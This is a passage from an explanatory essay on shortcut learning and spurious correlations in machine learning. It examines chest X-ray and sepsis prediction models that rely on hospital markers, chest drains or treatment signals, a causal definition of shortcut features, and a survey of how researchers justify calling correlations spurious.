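Some of these mistakes may be debatable. For example, the paper gives 47 × 40 as a problem without a shortcut, though many people would solve it by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero. But a model that never answers no isn't distinguishing between problems, so unclear labels can't explain the whole result.

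The models were better at recognizing a shortcut in a finished solution, and GPT-4.1-mini did so correctly 91% of the time. They were much worse at inventing problems. Each model tried to write 96 pairs of problems, one with a given shortcut and one without, and between 2 and 23 pairs per model passed all the checks. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the models can carry out shortcuts without understanding when they work. All five models are small or older, so the strongest current ones may do better.

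### What controlled experiments can show

As with image models, changing a cue can show that a language model or a robot relies on it, but not whether the system should. For example, removing "not" from a text should usually change a language model's answer about it, but a robot with a clear instruction should ignore the colour of a cup.

Varying the professor's accuracy and telling the model what it is would be a better experiment on hints than removing them. In the four-choice example, a solver who is right 40% of the time alone should follow a professor who is right more than 40% of the time and otherwise keep its own answer. Experimenters could compare this threshold with the accuracy at which the model starts following the professor. The comparison would show whether the model relies on the hint too much or too little, without assuming that hints are irrelevant.

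Such an experiment would still assume that the only aim is to get the right answer. But whether the solver may use the professor's answer depends on why someone set the problem, and two people can set the same problem with the same hint for different reasons.

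## Hospital models and a survey of how researchers judge relevance

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenters chose or planted the cue. In hospitals, cues come from how staff treat patients and store images, and researchers often discover them only after a model has scored surprisingly well.

### A trace of the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% for Mount Sinai, 1.2% for NIH and 1.0% for Indiana. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing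 gives an AUC of 0.5.

A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients had an AUC of 0.861.

In the combined test, about three-quarters of the comparisons were between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, so a network could get them right by recognizing the hospital. The network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so the drop in Indiana doesn't mean that it was worse at reading lungs there.

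The team tested this explanation by selecting groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the pictures overall.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did at the original hospitals and the worse they seemed to do in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

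Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai pictures. Maps of the areas that most influenced its answers highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The pneumonia networks may have used the token too, but the team did not test this. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH picture were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

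The token is an effect of the hospital, and its graph is pneumonia ← hospital → token, as with the mast's shadow in case B. The hospital may also affect the label directly, because the Mount Sinai labels counted a picture as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Similar traces exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images from these scanners. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% versus 32.8%). A system used only at Mount Sinai could reasonably treat the type of scanner as evidence about pneumonia, but its predictions would become less accurate if the departments exchanged scanners.

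### A trace of the collection

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained models to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and about 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such data let a system "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning any signs of disease.

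The models lost half of their predictive performance on pictures from the Valencia region of Spain. To find out why, the team swapped the left/right markers between positive and negative pictures. Adding a marker typical of the COVID-19 pictures raised the models' estimated odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. These swaps are stronger evidence that the models relied on the markers than a map of influential areas would be, because the team changed the markers directly.

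The marker comes from how the pictures were collected, so its link to the disease is sampling-induced. Taking both kinds of picture from one region did not solve the problem, since models trained on the Spanish pictures also did badly elsewhere. But more careful collection can remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in a popular COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three assembled by medical professionals.

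Other cues are harder to classify. Staff use portable machines, which can take the X-ray from a different direction, for patients who are too unstable to move. The direction may therefore depend on the disease through a decision about care. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize this direction, and the patient's sex, equally well in new hospitals, so a model might pass a test at a new hospital partly by using such cues. If more men than women have COVID-19 everywhere, sex is reliable evidence of the disease, but the doctor already knows the patient's sex and ordered the X-ray to learn something else.

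### A trace of the treatment

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a drain to let it out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a radiologist working on the study reviewed a network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

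The paper calls the drain a "non-causal image feature", but the disease does cause it, through the doctor's diagnosis:

pneumothorax → diagnosis → drain.

The drain is thus an effect of the target, like the vehicle's shadow in case A or the ink marks around skin lesions. It predicts well wherever doctors treat the disease this way, but it is useless for diagnosing untreated patients because none of them has a drain, whether or not they have the disease.

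A system that has learned to associate drains with pneumothorax can harm untreated patients by underestimating their risk. Suppose 10% of the training pictures show a pneumothorax, and drains appear in 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The absence of a drain then multiplies the odds of disease by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Now suppose 10% of untreated patients have the disease, and one of them has a lung sign that is 20 times as likely with a pneumothorax as without one. The correct probability for that patient is 69%, but a system that also counts the missing drain will estimate 32%. Untreated patients have no drain whether or not they have the disease, so its absence is not evidence against a pneumothorax, just as a missing shadow on a cloudy day is not evidence against a vehicle.

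Even a correct answer based on the drain has little value, because somebody has already diagnosed the patient. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that treated cases are usually benign, while untreated ones can be fatal. A good average score can therefore hide the system's failures on the patients who most need it.

The difference in AUC doesn't prove that the network used drains, because doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder to see. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found better performance with drains in two collections, but this could have the same explanation.

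In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) tested an ordinary network on two groups of patients. It scored 0.995 when every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no healthy patient did, but 0.226 when only the healthy patients had drains. In the second group, it usually ranked healthy patients with drains above ill patients without them, which the size of the pneumothorax can't easily explain. Kina and Petersen had deliberately strengthened the correlation between drains and pneumothorax in the training data, so the result shows what networks can learn from such data, not how often hospital systems learn it.

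Their remedy corrects for how common the disease was in each group during training. Suppose 75% of the training pictures with a drain showed a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. Resetting both rates to 50% changes a score of 0.5 to 0.25 for a patient with a drain and 0.75 for a patient without one. This kind of correction raised the network's AUC in the reversed test from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network must also have learned something about lungs. But the correction doesn't change the order of scores within a group, so in an emergency department where nobody has a drain, it would make the probabilities more accurate without improving the ranking of patients.

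Some models do not have this weakness. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) first located the lungs, then examined the patches most likely to show a pneumothorax, and report comparable performance with and without tubes. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found only a small gap for a model trained on medical images and reports, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, three of the five images they inspected were labelled "no drain" but showed one, so the true gap is uncertain.

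### Sepsis warnings in use

Systems that read medical records can also rely on signs that a patient is already being treated. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's first version used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection.

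Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the Epic sepsis model using only the information available before patients received tests or treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss under these conditions. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that accuracy fell from 87% to 53% and concludes that the model had learned "clinician suspicion, not physiology". *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning time of zero minutes in two emergency departments.

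The second version does better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, the AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the inputs still include medication and procedures, so traces of treatment can be among a model's inputs without accounting for most of its accuracy. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

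The target also depends partly on treatment, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model had warned about a patient whose sepsis nobody treated, the study would have counted the warning as a false alarm.

### Defining shortcuts by their place in a causal graph

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, offer a definition that covers all these traces. It uses *paths*, which are chains of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path is *open* if it can make the two variables correlate. Holding fixed a variable in the middle of a path normally closes the path. The exception is a *collider*, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. A collider keeps the path closed unless it or one of its effects is held fixed.

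Inclusion in the COVID-19 collection is a collider because both a picture's source and its disease status affected it. The collection included only positive pictures from publications or websites and negative pictures from NIH, so source and disease status are perfectly correlated within it.

The definition sorts features into three types:

- A *non-shortcut feature* is connected to the target only by open paths that stay the same between training and use. Cloudy patches in the lungs are the paper's example for COVID-19.
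- A *shortcut feature* has at least one open path to the target that does not stay the same. An example is a hospital's watermark on its X-rays.
- An *irrelevant feature*, such as the number of ribs, has no open path to the target in the training data.

With enough data, a network will learn to ignore irrelevant features. But designers can't tell shortcut features from non-shortcut ones using the training data alone, so Bellamy and colleagues say that they need expert knowledge of how the places where the network will be used differ. Designers should then remove the shortcut features, for example by cropping out the watermarks.

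This improves on the rule "rely only on causes", because both shortcut and non-shortcut features can be causes of the target, effects of it, or neither. A vehicle's shadow is a shortcut feature for a detector that also works at night, but not for one that works only in sunlight. The drain example shows that "place of use" has to include the stage of care, because the path from disease to drain may be the same in every hospital but doesn't exist yet when a patient first arrives.

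Bellamy and colleagues admit that they have no quantitative definition of a path that stays the same. Another problem is that, read strictly, the phrase "at least one" makes cloudy patches a shortcut feature that designers should remove, even though they are the main sign of disease in the picture. Other lung diseases also cause cloudy patches and may be more common in places where COVID-19 is common, so the patches have a second path to COVID-19, through the place, which may change at a new hospital. It would be more useful to ask how much of a feature's predictive value depends on paths that change.

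### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

Researchers seldom draw such graphs before calling a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines what they mean by the word. Bell and Wang searched for papers that used "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", found 713, and took a random sample of 200. They removed irrelevant or low-quality papers, which left 49, and added 16 frequently cited works. Bell and Wang each read all 65 separately, then agreed on a list of themes.

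In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. This definition includes the link between a barometer's reading and a storm, even though that link is useful. Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers usually call a correlation spurious for one or more of four other reasons.

Some papers appeal to *relevance* to decide which cues are spurious. One called flowers a spurious cue for insects because flowers are not part of an insect. Bell and Wang object that such papers leave "relevant" undefined. In their example, a well-known image collection labels a photograph of someone holding a fish "tench". Only the fish counts as relevant, because the collection has a category for tench but none for anglers.

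Researchers who appeal to *generalizability* call a correlation spurious if it fails outside the training data. The criticism is that they rarely say which other data they mean. Every correlation fails under some possible distribution, so without a limit on which distributions count, all correlations would be spurious. Even a "natural" change could mean pictures from another city or from another continent, and a correlation might hold in one but not the other.

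Researchers appeal to *human-likeness* when they object that networks recognize objects by texture while people go by shape. But most psychological studies of perception used people from Western, educated and rich societies, and some of the findings change substantially elsewhere. Bell and Wang also question whether imitating people is the right goal, since developers of medical systems often want their systems to outperform doctors.

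The remaining reason is *harmfulness*. In a popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so models trained to recognize hair colour tend to use gender. Researchers object because gender is a protected attribute, even though this use is unlikely to do much harm. Bell and Wang argue that somebody has to specify which harms count.

### The metal token and the vehicle's shadow

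The four reasons lead to different answers for the same cue. The next table applies them to the token as a sign of pneumonia and to a vehicle's shadow as a sign of the vehicle.

| Reason | Metal token | Vehicle's shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Spurious, because it is not a sign of disease | Spurious if only the vehicle's own pixels count, but not if the task is to find vehicles by any evidence |
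| Generalizability | Acceptable at the original hospitals while their patients and tokens stay the same, spurious elsewhere | Acceptable in sunlight, spurious at night if the system treats a missing shadow as a missing vehicle |
| Human-likeness | Spurious, because radiologists look for pneumonia in the lungs | Acceptable, because people use shadows too |
| Harmfulness | Spurious if it leads to missed diagnoses | Depends on whether a mistake causes a crash or a small error in a traffic count |

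Relying on the token could be acceptable if the only goal is accuracy at the two original hospitals, but not if the goal is for the system to read X-rays as a radiologist does. Matching radiologists is a reason to rely on the shadow, but the rule that excluded flowers as a feature for classifying pictures of insects would exclude the shadow too.

Bell and Wang use the token as an opening example and ask which of the four faults it illustrates. They say the pneumonia model detected it, although Zech and colleagues found it with the network that identified hospitals. The four reasons still apply to any pneumonia model that uses the token, but whether a particular model does so has to be tested separately.

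### Predictive but harmful cues

A cue can be reliable and still be objectionable. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so mentioning one is evidence that a comment is abusive. Bell and Wang call this correlation true and stable. But systems that use it penalize innocent comments, and Bell and Wang cite a study in which such systems often rated neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

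Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of comments mentioning a certain group are abusive, compared with 5% of other comments, and that an ambiguous phrase is three times as common in abusive comments as in innocent ones. A comment with the phrase then has a 43% chance of being abusive if it mentions the group and a 14% chance if it doesn't. If a website removes every comment whose chance of being abusive is above 40%, members of the group will lose innocent comments about their own lives that would have stayed up had they not mentioned the group. The probabilities are correct, so estimating them more accurately would not resolve the complaint.

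A result that Kina and Petersen take from research on fairness makes the conflict precise. Let p be the proportion of a group's comments that are abusive, a the average score of its abusive comments and b the average score of its innocent ones. If the scores are correct probabilities, their overall average must equal p:

pa + (1 − p)b = p, so p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a).

If a and b are the same for two groups, p must be the same too, unless the system is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). So when abuse is more common in comments about one group, an imperfect system that gives correct probabilities for both groups must, on average, treat innocent or abusive comments about one group differently from those about the other.

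The same equation applies to patients with and without drains. The reason to equalize these groups is medical, because the system has to work for people who haven't had treatment yet. A website might moderate exactly the mixture of comments in its training data, so the reason for treating comments equally has to be fairness.

A causal test wouldn't exclude the cue, because people who intend to abuse a group tend to mention it, which makes the mention a stable effect of the target. Hiring is an even clearer example. Suppose the target is whether past managers would have hired an applicant, and those managers were prejudiced against women. Gender would be a cause of the target, so even the strict rule "rely only on causes" would allow its use. The objection to using gender is that nobody should be turned down for a job because of past prejudice.

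Some objections to using protected attributes concern unreliability as well as possible injustice. Mirugwe describes X-ray models that used signs of patients' race, sex and age, which correlated with disease in the training hospitals but not elsewhere. Tests at other hospitals can detect this failure. Causal knowledge also helps with the moral objections, for example by showing whom the mistakes would harm or whether a system can still infer gender after designers remove it from the inputs. But it doesn't determine how much accuracy a company should give up for equal treatment.

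### Is spuriousness "in the eye of the beholder"?

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious seems to depend more often on what developers or users want than on a property of the data. Their survey is good evidence that researchers use "spurious" to mean several different things, so two papers can both report progress on "spurious correlations" while solving different problems.

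The survey is weaker evidence about how people decide which cues to use. Published papers contain the justifications that authors chose to print, and Bell and Wang acknowledge that they did not observe laboratories at work. They also don't report how many of the 65 papers gave each reason.

How researchers judge relevance also can't show which cues a model ought to use. If all 65 papers had called backgrounds irrelevant, a lake would still be evidence that a distant bird is a duck. A hospital's watermark would still provide no information at a hospital that doesn't use one, even if every paper had approved of relying on it.

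Woodward's point about variables also applies to cues. Once people have fixed the task and the conditions, the facts determine whether a cue is reliable. Two researchers who want to detect pneumonia in Indiana can't both be right if one says that knowing how NIH and Mount Sinai mark their X-rays will help and the other says it won't.

Bell and Wang could accept most of this reply. They say that judging relevance takes a clear specification of the task, and that judging generalizability means deciding which data matter, so their slogan goes further than their argument. But the reply works only if somebody can say where and when the system will operate, which the developers of a widely sold product may not know. And for harmful cues, tests can measure how many innocent comments a website removes, but not how many it would be acceptable to remove.

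Observing a hospital model can likewise show which features it relies on, but not which ones it should rely on. A network that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax could sensibly be used to search an archive for past cases, but not in an emergency department.
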